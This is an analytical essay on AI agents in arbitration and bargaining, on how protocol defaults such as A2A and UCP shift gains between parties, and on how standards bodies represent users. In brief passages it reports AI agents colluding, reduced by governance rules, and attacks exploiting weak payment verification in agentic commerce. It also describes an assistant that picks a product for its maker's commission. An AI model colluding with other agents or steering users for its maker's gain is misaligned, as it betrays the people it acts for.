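An AI system already drafts decisions in real disputes. The American Arbitration Association, which is also behind the Legal Context Protocol, made its AI arbitrator available on 3 November 2025. Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes it as the first from a major arbitration institution. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone.

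The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a four-step process. The parties submit their claims and evidence. They confirm that the AI has summarised their submissions accurately. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. Finally, a human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the award. Both parties must agree to use the system; otherwise, they get an ordinary arbitration.

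In its fact sheet, the American Arbitration Association (2025) claims cost savings of at least 35% and time savings of 20–25%. These savings may matter a lot to a small builder who couldn't otherwise afford to pursue a claim. Letting the parties correct the summary is also a good safeguard because it catches misunderstandings before they affect the result.

The AI arbitrator applies the contract and the law rather than looking for the deal with the largest sum or product, so whoever wrote the contract and the law decided whose interests count. According to the law firm Troutman, it also learned from the association's past construction awards. If those awards were too generous to one side, its drafts probably will be too. The human arbitrator can correct a bad draft, but someone who starts from a finished, well-cited document may not look hard for a different answer. A useful test would be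 how often arbitrators change the outcome in the draft.

### Krier's plan for bargaining at scale

Some proposals would have agents bargain over more than purchases. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everyone has a personal advocate agent. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The proposal builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that people can settle conflicts themselves if bargaining is cheap enough. In one example, a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to enter its street and broadcasts it. A delivery truck's agent then pays the residents or takes another route, while a neighbour in labour gets through free.

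Such deals often need a mediator too. If a developer needs every homeowner on a street to agree, the last one to do so can demand a very high payment. Krier suggests a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at the same price for everyone. Krier claims that honesty is then the best strategy, because homeowners gain nothing by overstating their minimum.

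That isn't true in general. Suppose three homeowners would accept €10,000, €20,000 and €30,000. If all three must agree and get the same price, the club has to ask for €30,000 each. If the developer would pay €120,000 in total, any one homeowner could raise everyone's payment to €40,000 by claiming that as a minimum. That homeowner would risk losing the deal, but people take that risk in ordinary haggling. Another of Krier's safeguards, a recurring fee on the price that a persistent overbidder claims, would help.

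Krier recognises that bargaining has to start from some assignment of rights. If residents have a right to quiet, a noisy neighbour has to pay them, but if the neighbour has a right to make noise, the residents have to pay. Krier calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality", and gives the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he urgently needs cash. The essay would leave the starting rights to existing law and democratic politics, and enforcement to the courts. It also suggests public vouchers for agents, and equal votes in place of payments for some community decisions. Somebody would still have to decide which questions to settle by vote and which by payment.

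Readers raised several good objections on the Cosmos Institute's site, where the essay appeared. One worried that richer people would have better agents and could cheat the payment system or bribe whoever enforces the rules. Another pointed out that effort can be a useful signal, since a job application is weaker evidence of an applicant's interest when an AI can send thousands. A third doubted that companies would want to use computing power to haggle with every customer, and suggested large intermediary institutions. Krier also discussed inequality and the initial allocation of rights on the economics podcast Justified Posteriors.

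ARIA, a British government research funder, paid for Bottazzi and Park's experiment and is also funding similar ideas. In a programme thesis for ARIA, Obadia (2026) envisages agents that negotiate and verify agreements as people's "faithful representatives".

Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a small field test at a month-long gathering in California in June 2026. The organisers ran 239 agents, which held 11,593 negotiations about whom to introduce to whom. Of the 572 suggestions that reached people, 147 led to a conversation. About twenty residents wrote their own rules for how their agents should negotiate, without being asked.

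Residents also created 82 AI personas to divide a $10,000 community fund among 35 proposals. In each of ten rounds, every participating persona estimated how much good different amounts of money would do for each proposal, and an optimiser combined the estimates into a $1,000 allocation. The funded items included 3D-printer filament, a sauna and a study of trauma. One resident said their persona voted much as they would have, and another had to correct a vote. The residents didn't confirm the final allocation before it was recorded. The organisers concluded that people need ways to approve, correct and withdraw such decisions, and to appeal against them.

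### Four tests of neutrality

A mediator can follow its objective perfectly and still favour one party, so it makes sense to ask who built it, who pays for it, who makes it the default and who can appeal its decisions.

A mediator's builder can profit from a rule that looks impartial. In Madmon and Tennenholtz's data on bargaining agents, restricting both sides to most of Google's Gemini models raised their total gains by about 11%. If Google ran the platform, it could truthfully cite a result like that to justify a rule that also brings it more business. Tewolde and colleagues' experiment is a better example to follow, because the agents that would use the mediator proposed its plan, voted on it and knew it in advance.

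Payment matters because a dealer may use the same mediator a thousand times and the dishwasher's owner only once, so a mediator that depends on the dealer's fees has a reason to keep the dealer happy. In 2009 the National Arbitration Forum, which handled many credit-card debt cases in the United States, agreed to stop taking consumer disputes after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding ties to debt collectors. A fee that depends on reaching a deal creates a different bias. Hale and Gratch's human mediators earned a bonus only if the disputants agreed, which gave them a reason to push a reluctant party into a poor settlement. Public funding, as with Krier's vouchers, would weaken both incentives.

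The shop or the platform will probably choose the mediator by default. A dealer could insist on its own mediator through a required A2A extension. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents, argues that much depends on whether agents work within one platform or across several. An agent confined to one platform may be able to use only that platform's mediator. The American Arbitration Association's rule that both parties must opt in is a better default, though it would protect shoppers less if a standard contract could obtain their consent in advance.

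The more a mediator keeps secret, the harder its decisions are to appeal. A go-between that deletes everything after a failed deal also deletes any evidence that one of the agents lied. A party can refuse a proposer's settlement, but refusing is expensive for a café with a broken dishwasher. Arbitration awards bind both sides, and American courts overturn them only on narrow grounds such as fraud or evident bias. To challenge a proposal of C, the café would need to know both the rule and the numbers behind it. The mediator might have been protecting the dealer as the worse-off side, or it might have applied Nash's rule and assumed that the café couldn't wait. The café could disprove that assumption by producing a rival offer, but only if the mediator had disclosed the assumption.

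## Whether protocols decide between people's interests

Some of the rules that the A2A and UCP committees approve have the same effect as a vote on how much a shopper's pound matters compared with a shop's. A different rule would leave one person better off and another worse off, even if the people and what they wanted stayed the same. The committees hold no such vote, and neither protocol has an objective that people can write down and argue about, as a mediator does.

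A protocol rule decides between people's interests only if it changes who gains and the parties can't easily cancel that change in their own deal. The rule must also come from the protocol, not from a shop's terms, a model's tendencies or consumer law.

### Rules without players

In mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to design such rules, a set of rules without the players' preferences is called a game form. The philosopher Allan Gibbard used the term in a 1973 paper on voting. A game form fixes what each party may do and which outcome follows from everyone's choices:

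outcome = g(s₁, …, sₙ)

Here s₁ is the first party's move, such as offering £70, and n is the number of parties. The function g is the rule that turns all their moves into one result. Preferences affect that result only through the moves the parties choose, so two rules can turn the same preferences into different results.

In the table's example, a bicycle is worth £100 to a buyer and costs the seller £60 to supply. Both sides know both figures, and only g changes.

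| Rule | Price | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price is fixed at £80 | £80 | £20 | £20 |
| The seller makes one final offer | £99 | £1 | £39 |
| The buyer makes one final offer | £61 | £39 | £1 |

Whoever makes the final offer leaves the other side £1 as a reason to accept. The buyer therefore gets £1 of the £40 joint gain when the seller makes the final offer and £39 when the buyer makes it, although neither person's preferences change and nobody votes. When the seller makes the final offer, the result is the one a planner would choose if the planner gave the buyer's interests a weight of one-fortieth. No planner set that weight, so the protocol decides between the two people's interests only in effect.

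What each side knows can matter as much as who makes the offer. Suppose the seller still makes one final offer but knows only that the buyer's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between £60 and £100. Asking £99 would almost always lose the sale. The seller's best offer is now £80, which balances the profit on a sale against the chance of making one. A buyer with a £100 ceiling gains £20 instead of £1, so keeping the ceiling private is worth £19 to this buyer. An assistant that puts the budget in UCP's optional intent field loses the buyer that £19, even though the field has nothing to do with who makes offers.

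### When the bicycle doesn't arrive

Now suppose that 10% of deliveries fail after the seller has spent the £60. If the buyer bears the loss, they pay £80 for a 90% chance of a £100 bicycle, so they gain £10 on average. The seller gains £20. If the seller has to refund the price, the buyer gains £20 nine times out of ten, or £18 on average. The seller keeps £80 nine times out of ten but always spends £60, which leaves £12 on average.

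| Who bears the loss | Price | Buyer's expected gain | Seller's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | £80 | £10 | £20 |
| Seller | £80 | £18 | £12 |
| Buyer | £75 | £15 | £15 |
| Seller | £83.33 | £15 | £15 |

At £80, the refund rule raises the buyer's share of the joint gain from a third to three-fifths. But the last two rows show that the pair can cancel this effect by changing the price. If they want to split the gain equally, they settle on £75 when the buyer bears the loss and about £83.33 when the seller does, and each gains £15 either way.

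Ronald Coase made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the herd would end up the same size whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage, because the two would agree on whatever gave them the most to share. The law would still affect which of them was richer. The bicycle deal gives even less reason to think defaults matter, because the buyer and seller haven't yet set a price and can adjust it to offset a default's whole effect.

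If agents can reprice a deal in milliseconds, a committee's default refund rule may hardly matter. This is a serious objection to reading a value choice into every default, but Coase himself thought that bargaining was seldom free, and agents remove only some of the obstacles.

### What stops people bargaining around a default

Many shops post one price for everybody, so a buyer who dislikes the refund rule can't trade it for a discount. The posted price may adjust over time, but only for the average buyer. Suppose half the bicycle seller's customers live in a city where 2% of deliveries fail, and half on an island where 18% fail. The average is still 10%, so the seller posts £75 or £83.33 for everybody, depending on the refund rule.

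| | Buyer bears the loss, price £75 | Seller refunds, price £83.33 |
|---|---|---|
| City buyer's expected gain | £23.00 | £16.33 |
| Island buyer's expected gain | £7.00 | £13.67 |

The seller and the buyers as a group each average £15 under both rules, but the refund rule moves £6.67 from each city buyer to each island buyer. A default that doesn't change the split between buyers and sellers can still shift money among buyers, who can't bargain over it because they never deal with one another.

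The rule can also change the total gain the two sides share. Suppose £3 of better packing would cut the failure rate from 10% to 2%. If the price is fixed at £80 and the buyer bears the loss, packing costs the seller £3 and brings in nothing, so the seller packs the bicycle badly. If the seller refunds, packing raises the seller's expected gain from £12 to £15.40 and the buyer's from £18 to £19.60. If bargaining cost nothing, a buyer who bore the loss would pay for the packing. In practice, the two sides would have to agree on it and the buyer would have to check that it happened. If this costs more than the £5 that packing adds to their joint gain, they will leave the default in place.

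Faster software doesn't remove the obstacle of private information. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any rule some worthwhile sales must fail if each side knows only its own limit, neither can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile, both can walk away, and nobody outside the deal adds money. The buyer can gain by understating the most it would pay, and the seller by overstating the least it would accept, so sometimes the buyer's stated limit falls below the seller's even though a sale would benefit both.

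To see the size of the effect, suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost could each be anything from £0 to £100, with every figure equally likely. The gains below are averages over all possible pairs, including those that don't trade.

| Rule | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed offers, with a price halfway between them | £7.03 | £7.03 | £14.06 |
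| The seller makes one final offer | £4.17 | £8.33 | £12.50 |
| The buyer makes one final offer | £8.33 | £4.17 | £12.50 |
| The price is fixed at £50 | £6.25 | £6.25 | £12.50 |

If every worthwhile sale took place, the total would be £16.67. With sealed offers, the pair trade only if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. The table is based on a standard pattern in which each side shades its offer by the amount that is most profitable given the other's shading. A buyer with a value of £80 then offers £61.67 and a seller with a cost of £60 asks for £65, so they lose a sale that would have gained them £20 in total. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no rule can achieve a total above £14.06 in this case. Somebody has to choose among rules that fall short in different ways. The choice between the two kinds of final offer affects only who gets the larger share.

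A go-between that sees both figures doesn't escape this result, because the agents can shade what they tell it.

Unequal bargaining power can make a default meant to protect buyers worthless to them. If the seller knows the most the buyer will pay and makes the only offer, the price will be just under £90 when the buyer bears the loss and just under £100 when the seller refunds, so the buyer gains almost nothing in either case. If a committee gave buyers a right to refunds but let their assistants reveal the most they would pay, higher prices might cancel the benefit. Competition would limit this, since a buyer who can choose among several sellers needn't accept a price of £99.

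Some people also keep whatever terms they start with. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested this by giving mugs to 22 of 44 students and letting the students trade. About 11 mugs should have changed hands if it made no difference who started with one, but only one to four did in each round. AI agents presumably don't get attached to what they start with, but assistants in the Magentic Marketplace trials usually took the first offer they received, and an assistant that accepts an offer without negotiating also accepts its refund terms.

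### Five protocols and no votes

Protocols can therefore affect whose preferences prevail. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) examined the separate question of whether five protocols contained any procedure for group decisions as of June. It checked each protocol for six features: membership rules, structured deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and an audit trail for reconstructing decisions. Protocols earned two points for full support of a feature and one for partial support.

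| Protocol | Purpose | Features with partial support | Score out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | Membership | 1 |
| IBM's Agent Communication Protocol | Structured messages | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Routing messages | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Registries of agents' identity and reputation on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

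No protocol fully supported any feature, and none even partly supported voting, dissent or human escalation. A2A's specification is consistent with the result on voting and dissent, since none of its eight task states records a vote or a losing position.

The zeros for human escalation are too harsh. A2A can pause a task for authorisation, and MCP lets a server ask the user for input partway through a job. Kang and Diponegoro discuss MCP's feature but don't count it, because it doesn't send group decisions to a person with authority over them. Yet they give A2A a point for membership because agents publish cards, even though they note that publishing a card isn't the same as joining anything. If publishing a card earns a point, each pause should too, which would raise both protocols to 2. One objection is that the client behind an A2A task may be software, so a human might not answer.

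The paper gets several dates wrong. It puts Google's transfer of A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, puts it in June 2025, two months after the public launch. A2A had therefore been public for about 14 months when the paper described it as available for "6+ months". The paper also dates A2A's extension mechanism to May 2026, though Google had presented AP2 as an A2A extension the previous September. IBM's protocol, one of the two top scorers, had merged into A2A in August 2025, so it was no longer a separate competitor. These mistakes don't affect the finding on votes, and the longer history slightly strengthens the observation that nobody had built a governance extension for A2A.

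The protocols may aggregate preferences even though they don't include voting. Kang and Diponegoro define voting as aggregation with a quorum, rounds and a way of resolving positions, and they treat payments and resource allocation as separate matters. In their worked example, five agents inside one company decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. A vote suits this group well because it needs a single answer and all five agents have the same principal.

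When two customers want the last pump, the dealer sells it to whoever is first in the queue. The customers don't need to agree on anything, and a vote between them would be tied. In other deals, the outcome depends on a price or a final offer.

In a vote, though, unlike in a queue, participants know that a decision is under way, and a record can show who lost. An A2A agent can reject a request without giving a reason, so the customer who misses out on the pump may never learn that anyone else wanted it. The paper is better evidence that these decisions are hard to see than that protocols lack aggregation.

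### Protocols as plumbing

Many engineers would say this is too much to expect of a message format. In CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), Kevin Paige of the security company C1.ai compares MCP and A2A to dial tones, because they connect agents to tools and to each other but don't settle who is allowed to connect. The article says both protocols define how an agent presents its credentials and leave each business to decide what those credentials permit.

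The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes how Eon, a cloud data company, moved three of its assistant's specialist agents behind the A2A protocol. The engineers found that A2A doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. They would still choose A2A.

Changing the model changes the result, as we would expect if the values are in the models and apps. Agents' readiness to accept a first offer varied widely from one model to another, as did the effect of a product's position on the page, and no standard prescribes either behavior.

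Changing the rules while keeping the same models changes the result. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, the same models cooperated far more with a mediator than without one. Kang and Diponegoro cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a set of governance rules cut collusion between AI agents from 50% to 5.6%. Both experiments used invented settings, and neither tested A2A or UCP, but they show that the models' values alone can't explain the results.

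An article on agentic commerce from the Agentic AI Foundation reports that researchers found 33 protocol vulnerabilities across three commerce platforms in July 2026. Their attacks exploited weak verification in the payment process and worked whichever model powered the agent. Such vulnerabilities are errors rather than expressions of anyone's priorities, but somebody still loses money when a thief exploits one.

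In *Foundation Protocol*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) give a more general reply, describing a protocol as an agreement on which roles exist, what messages mean, what authority one party has delegated, and which changes of state are allowed. Between agents, a message may itself start a payment or hand over authority. Their description is close to the definition of a game form, since it covers the permitted moves and some of their consequences. They are promoting their own protocol, which has built-in receipts and dispute signals, so they have a reason to emphasise what existing protocols omit.

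A missing field can also limit what a well-meaning business can do. If a request doesn't show whose it is, a repair firm can't give priority to a customer who depends on a broken stairlift, unless it finds out another way. Edwards (2026) reports in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* that the most downloaded identity standard, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, identifies the agent making a request but not the person it acts for. Edwards runs two companies that work on this kind of problem, Authrty and cheqd, but this finding matches Eon's.

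The objection that protocols are just plumbing is therefore much stronger for some rules than for others. A2A doesn't cover prices, refunds or rankings, so most of what happens to the bicycle buyer would depend on what other people build on top of it. The UCP standard itself requires an allergen warning to appear next to the item, whichever model the assistant uses.

### How many people the rules reach

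A rule can't favour anyone if nobody uses it. According to a caption in Rijo's A2A explainer, published in November 2026, only 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. The caption doesn't name the firms or define "use", so readers can't tell whether the other 17 are big assistant makers or small suppliers. The count is still a useful corrective to the figure of more than 150 organisations that back A2A.

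*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, published by APIs.io, a catalogue of software services, lists 421 providers that publish an Agent Card. Of these, 258 pass every structural check, 124 fail an important one, and 36 still keep the card at an old address where an up-to-date client won't look. By this count 61% conform, although APIs.io says on the same page that most published cards aren't really A2A. The conforming agents that list the most skills offer things like French company records and small cryptocurrency payments, which would be of little use to a dishwasher owner.

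Figures like these limit how much the committees can be deciding today, but they are weaker evidence about next year. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits in December 2025, and the project's own figure had reached nearly half a billion by July. When use grows that fast, a niche rule can become the default before anyone has reviewed it. A2A Protocol reports that Google Cloud, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry all have built-in support, so many businesses could start using A2A without specifically choosing it. UCP has already spread this way through Shopify's update.

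Edwards compared downloads, code contributions and GitHub stars as of 19 November and concluded that announcements predict little about use. In the same post, however, Edwards wrote that communication between agents and access to tools have "largely converged on A2A and MCP". These conclusions are compatible because A2A can be the leading standard for communication between agents while few companies have agents that communicate with each other yet.

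A2A's scope may also grow. The Linux Foundation says the protocol's roadmap includes consolidating work on registries. If that work produced a common rule for ranking results, A2A's committee would directly affect which dealers get business. It would be much easier to argue about that rule now than after thousands of companies had built on it.

### Leaving for another standard

Defenders of the committees can also point out that a business that dislikes one standard can adopt a rival or write an extension. That threat should discourage a committee from favouring its own members too heavily. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists at least half a dozen rivals, and PYMNTS doesn't expect a single winner in commerce. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) adds that open standards could make it easier to mix agents and tools from different providers,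 so a company unhappy with its supplier could replace it without rebuilding everything else.

A business will put up with a mildly unfair rule, however, if leaving the shared standard takes enough extra work. *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale* (Rijo, 2026) cites Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform. He estimates that custom integrations for deals with platforms that sell publishers' advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 on a shared standard. This is one executive's estimate for one industry, and AI coding tools may reduce the number of days.

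An extension works only if both sides support it, and a rival helps only if it has a different rule on the point in dispute. A shop that moves from UCP to the Agentic Commerce Protocol, for example, can still be the merchant of record. Rival standards also often have the same authors. Branscombe reports that people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face wrote Agentic Resource Discovery, a protocol launched last summer for finding agents and tools. Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow and others contributed. Five of those companies are among the eight on A2A's committee. Branscombe notes that the companies might want to write the discovery protocol because whoever controls how services are found can influence which ones are easy to find.

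The choice among rival protocols mostly belongs to businesses. On 6 October, Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol and the customer-service company Decagon launched PACT. Both address how a customer authorises an agent. In *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP*, poppy.md expects some of the competing standards to merge or fade. For now, a hotel can adopt whichever of the two suits it better, and its guests' agents will have to use that one.

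## How standards bodies have tried to represent users

Long before AI agents existed, people depended on standards they had no part in writing. In response, some web and internet standards bodies stated in their documents that users come first. The European Union goes further by paying organisations to represent people who can't attend the meetings.

### The web's order of priority

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), whose members are mostly dues-paying companies, publishes many of the web's standards. In 2007 its HTML group drew up a rule called the priority of constituencies. When interests conflict, users come first, then authors (the people who build websites), implementers (mainly browser makers), the people writing the specification, and finally theoretical purity. The rule appears in W3C's *HTML Design Principles* (2007), which the group voted 51 to 2 to publish, with one formal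 objection.

In 2007 the rule gave users' costs "more weight" than authors' costs, without specifying how much more. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2023) instructs designers to "always put user needs above all", then adds that the principle isn't absolute. The change in wording matters because a large enough cost to authors can outweigh a small benefit to users if users merely get more weight, but not under a strict ranking.

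Baron (2015), a browser engineer whose suggestion had inspired the rule, thought ranking the groups was subtly wrong. In Baron's view, users generally matter more because there are more of them, so a small benefit to each user adds up to more than a somewhat larger burden on each author.

Suppose a clearer returns page would take a shop's developer ten hours to build and save each customer one minute. With 2,000 customers, the page saves over 33 hours, so a strict ranking and Baron's approach both favour it. With 100 customers, it saves less than two hours, and only the strict ranking still favours it. Baron's approach is the mediator's sum rule and has the same weakness. If the page helped only a few blind customers, their minutes might never add up to ten hours.

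Neither version can make a company do the work. *Priority of Constituencies* (Kardell, 2026) gives the example of MathML, a format for displaying mathematics on web pages. Readers and authors would benefit from good support for it, but browser makers don't prioritise it or even belong to its working group. Volunteers and outside sponsors have done nearly all the work.

W3C's Technical Architecture Group maintains the rule and, according to Lafon of W3C, reviews every specification W3C produces. W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2020) describes the group as elected by W3C's members. Browser makers, who rank third in the order of priority, therefore help choose the people who apply it, while most users have no vote.

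### A change that protected users, and a standard that divided them

Users' needs shaped the design of the Accessibility Object Model, a proposed set of browser features for people with disabilities. An early version sent websites signals when somebody used assistive technology, such as a screen reader. A site could have used these signals to identify disabled visitors and treat them worse. The designers replaced the signals with ones that don't reveal whether a visitor uses assistive technology.

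W3C uses this case to illustrate its principle that websites shouldn't be able to detect assistive technology without the user's consent. The change put users' privacy ahead of a feature that would have been convenient for site authors. The priority of constituencies may not have caused the change, since the designers could have spotted the problem themselves.

The rule was much less helpful for Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), which lets browsers play copy-protected video. Employees of Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed EME in 2012. Opponents objected that copy protection stops people from making lawful copies, and that American law can punish researchers who bypass it to look for security flaws.

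Ranking users above everyone else doesn't settle conflicts between users. Both sides of the debate over encrypted video on the web could claim to put users first. In *On Encrypted Video and the Open Web*, W3C director Tim Berners-Lee pointed out that some users like to watch big-budget films at home and others like to experiment with code.

W3C approved EME in July 2017. W3C's *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (2017) justified the work by citing the hundreds of millions of people who want to watch videos online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and W3C member, appealed. In the resulting vote, 108 members supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained.

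According to EFF, another member had proposed a narrow compromise that would have protected only researchers who revealed that EME was leaking private data, but Netflix's representative dismissed it and W3C's chief executive effectively ended the discussion. EFF is not a neutral source, but the published standard contained no such protection, and EFF resigned from W3C. A consumer group with a vote can still lose, but EFF at least got a recorded vote and a public explanation, which no consumer group can get from UCP's council.

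### The internet is for end users

In August 2020 the Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), published RFC 8890, which Nottingham wrote on the board's behalf. *The Internet is for End Users* argues that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. The document is only advice, though the IETF's standards appear in the same series, Requests for Comments (RFCs).

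End users here are the people whose activities a standard supports, even indirectly. The end users of a protocol for managing routers, for instance, are the people on the network, not the engineer who configures the equipment. Even someone who appears in another person's photograph is an end user.

This breadth is a problem for shopping agents, because Nottingham counts sellers as possible end users too. If the parts dealer is one person working from a garage, the dealer and the dishwasher's owner are both end users, and the rule favours neither. The rule is more useful against a company that runs the assistant or the marketplace between them.

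When end users' needs conflict, Nottingham advises minimising harm. For example, it is a bad trade-off to improve the internet for people in one country if doing so could harm people elsewhere. This advice works well for surveillance, where the harm to one group can be severe, but less well for the bicycle seller's refund rule, where helping island buyers costs city buyers just as much.

In RFC 8890, Nottingham acknowledges that the IETF doesn't know what users want. He writes that engineers can't assume their own experience is typical and should meet the people a decision affects at events those people already attend. He also writes that civil society groups should be a main channel for hearing from users, though they rarely have the staff to take part widely and may not represent everyone.

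### What human-rights reviews have changed

The IETF's research arm had already tried a more detailed method in RFC 8280 (2017), which gave engineers a list of questions about how a protocol might affect human rights. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations* (RFC 9620), by Grover and ten Oever, updated it in 2024. One question is whether a protocol exposes information that network operators could use to treat some traffic worse. A reviewer of UCP might similarly ask whether a shop could use the optional context field to treat some buyers worse.

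Any participant can carry out a review by studying the draft, interviewing experts or affected people, or testing working software. Grover and ten Oever warn that late reviews are less likely to change much, but they don't tell engineers how to balance rights against other goals. A group can therefore answer every question without changing its design.

A 2018 dispute concerned a draft extension that would have let the companies that manage internet domain names record that an outside service had verified a registration. IETF's *HR Review* assessed the draft using RFC 8280, and the reviewer later proposed adding a section on human rights. In a message archived by the IETF (2018), one participant urged the group to ignore the proposed text as "unhelpful, tendentious and a distraction".

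Another participant had a better objection, which was that an abusive government that could force a registry to obey the verification codes could already force it to delete domain names, so the extension would give it no new power. Ten Oever argued in reply, in *Privacy and HR considerations for draft-ietf-regext-verificationcode*, that a standard would make the practice easier and more normal. Both points have some force, since a government that already has the power to do something may still do it less often when it's difficult.

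*Verification Code Extension for the Extensible Provisioning Protocol (EPP)* (Gould, 2019) was last revised in January 2019 and expired in July. Drafts lapse for many reasons, so its expiry is weak evidence that the review stopped it.

Broader studies have found little effect. After 65 interviews and two years of observing the IETF, Cath concluded in *The Technology We Choose to Create* (2021) that advocates had "limited success" in getting engineers to use RFC 8280. Most engineers saw protocols as voluntary tools and thought it wasn't their place to prescribe how people used them. Cath co-authored RFC 8280, so she had little reason to play down its success.

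*Human Rights in the Internet Engineering Task Force* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 3,377 emails containing the words "human rights". A new group of advocates emerged around 2013, but their ideas seem to have spread little beyond them. This method would miss the great deal of privacy work that IETF engineers have done without using the phrase. The advocates may therefore have had more influence than the emails suggest, though Cath's interviews also suggest it was limited.

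### Paying for a seat in Europe

EU Regulation 1025/2012 requires Europe's standards organisations to encourage and facilitate effective participation by consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses. It also lets the EU fund organisations that represent these groups across Europe: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation for workers, ECOS for the environment and Small Business Standards for small firms.

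These organisations can send experts to committees and comment on drafts, but they have no vote on the final text at CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies that write most European product standards. National standards bodies vote there, and those from larger countries get more votes.

A persistent consumer representative can change a standard, as ANEC did for home appliances in Europe. Under the international safety standard, manufacturers state that an appliance isn't intended for people with reduced physical or mental capabilities, including children, unless someone supervises or instructs them. ANEC campaigned for European standards to cover these people. The European version now generally lets manufacturers say that children from the age of eight and people with reduced capabilities can use an appliance with supervision or instruction. Designers therefore have to consider these users when they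 assess its hazards.

Assessments of the system as a whole are less encouraging. In its 2022 standardisation strategy, the European Commission called on the standards organisations to modernise their governance so that it fully represented the public interest, small businesses, civil society and users. This suggests that ten years of the regulation had not achieved such representation. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. About 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

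Attendance figures don't measure influence, since one well-prepared expert can change a clause that fifty others haven't read. But a committee on shopping by AI agents would cover payments, privacy, contracts and accessibility, and a small consumer organisation might not have an expert in each.

### Who is working on agents now

The IETF has no membership fee, and anyone can join its mailing lists. Working group chairs judge whether there is "rough consensus" instead of holding a vote, and a steering group approves the result. The IETF is far more open than A2A's committee, though employers pay for most regular participants' time.

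By late 2026 the IETF's work on agents included several proposals, but neither of the two described here was an agreed standard. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) was intended as groundwork for standards. Rosenberg works for Five9, which sells call-centre software, and Jennings works for Cisco. They put the needs of the people who use agents first.

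In May, two Nokia employees and one China Mobile employee published a more detailed list of requirements. *Agentic AI Use Cases and Requirements* (Reddy, Sarker and Yao, 2026) would require an agent to explain what it plans to do and the possible consequences when it needs permission. If nobody answers in time, the agent must halt that part of the task, which protects a user who is asleep or on a plane.

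Two other requirements involve harder choices. The first is that when one agent passes work to another, every agent in the chain must be able to find out who authorised the task. This would fill the gap that Eon's engineers found in A2A and help a repair firm recognise a customer with a broken stairlift, but it would also reveal the customer's identity to specialist agents that may need only a part number.

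Reddy and colleagues also want agents to be able to mark some tasks as more urgent. Inside one company, a manager can decide what is urgent, but agents acting for strangers would have reason to exaggerate the urgency of their tasks, as with the repair appointment. The draft was due to expire on 23 November.

W3C's most relevant work is more about duties than message formats. W3C's *User Agents* (2026) sets out duties of protection, honesty and loyalty for browsers and for AI systems that act on websites for a user. The W3C architecture group published a first draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), in November 2025, and the finished document appeared on 22 October 2026. W3C's *AI and Web minutes* (2025), also from November 2025, recorded open questions about how users delegate to agents and who is liable for a transaction.

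Some of these duties apply directly to shopping agents. When a site requests several permissions, the user must be able to grant some and refuse others, which is hard to reconcile with the single bundled consent screen that Google asks of UCP merchants. An agent's maker may accept payment from others, but the agent must still put its user first. An assistant that picked the £52 pump because its maker earned a commission would breach this duty.

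The W3C note also extends the duty of loyalty to companies when they help decide what user agents can do. Because users "can be underrepresented in those decisions", the companies should take reasonable steps to find out what different users want and represent them. If Google accepted this duty, it would have to do this on UCP's council. But neither W3C nor its members have endorsed the note. Unlike the duties in Warner's AI AGENT Act, the note's duties would have no regulator to enforce them even if everyone adopted them.

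The note's account of EME shows how lenient the duty could be. W3C describes the browser makers as having negotiated with copyright owners on users' behalf, and a browser maker that negotiates a bad deal is still loyal if it was putting its users first. Outsiders can't easily check whether it was. Google, Apple and Microsoft all made browsers and also sold or rented films, so they had their own reasons to want copy protection.

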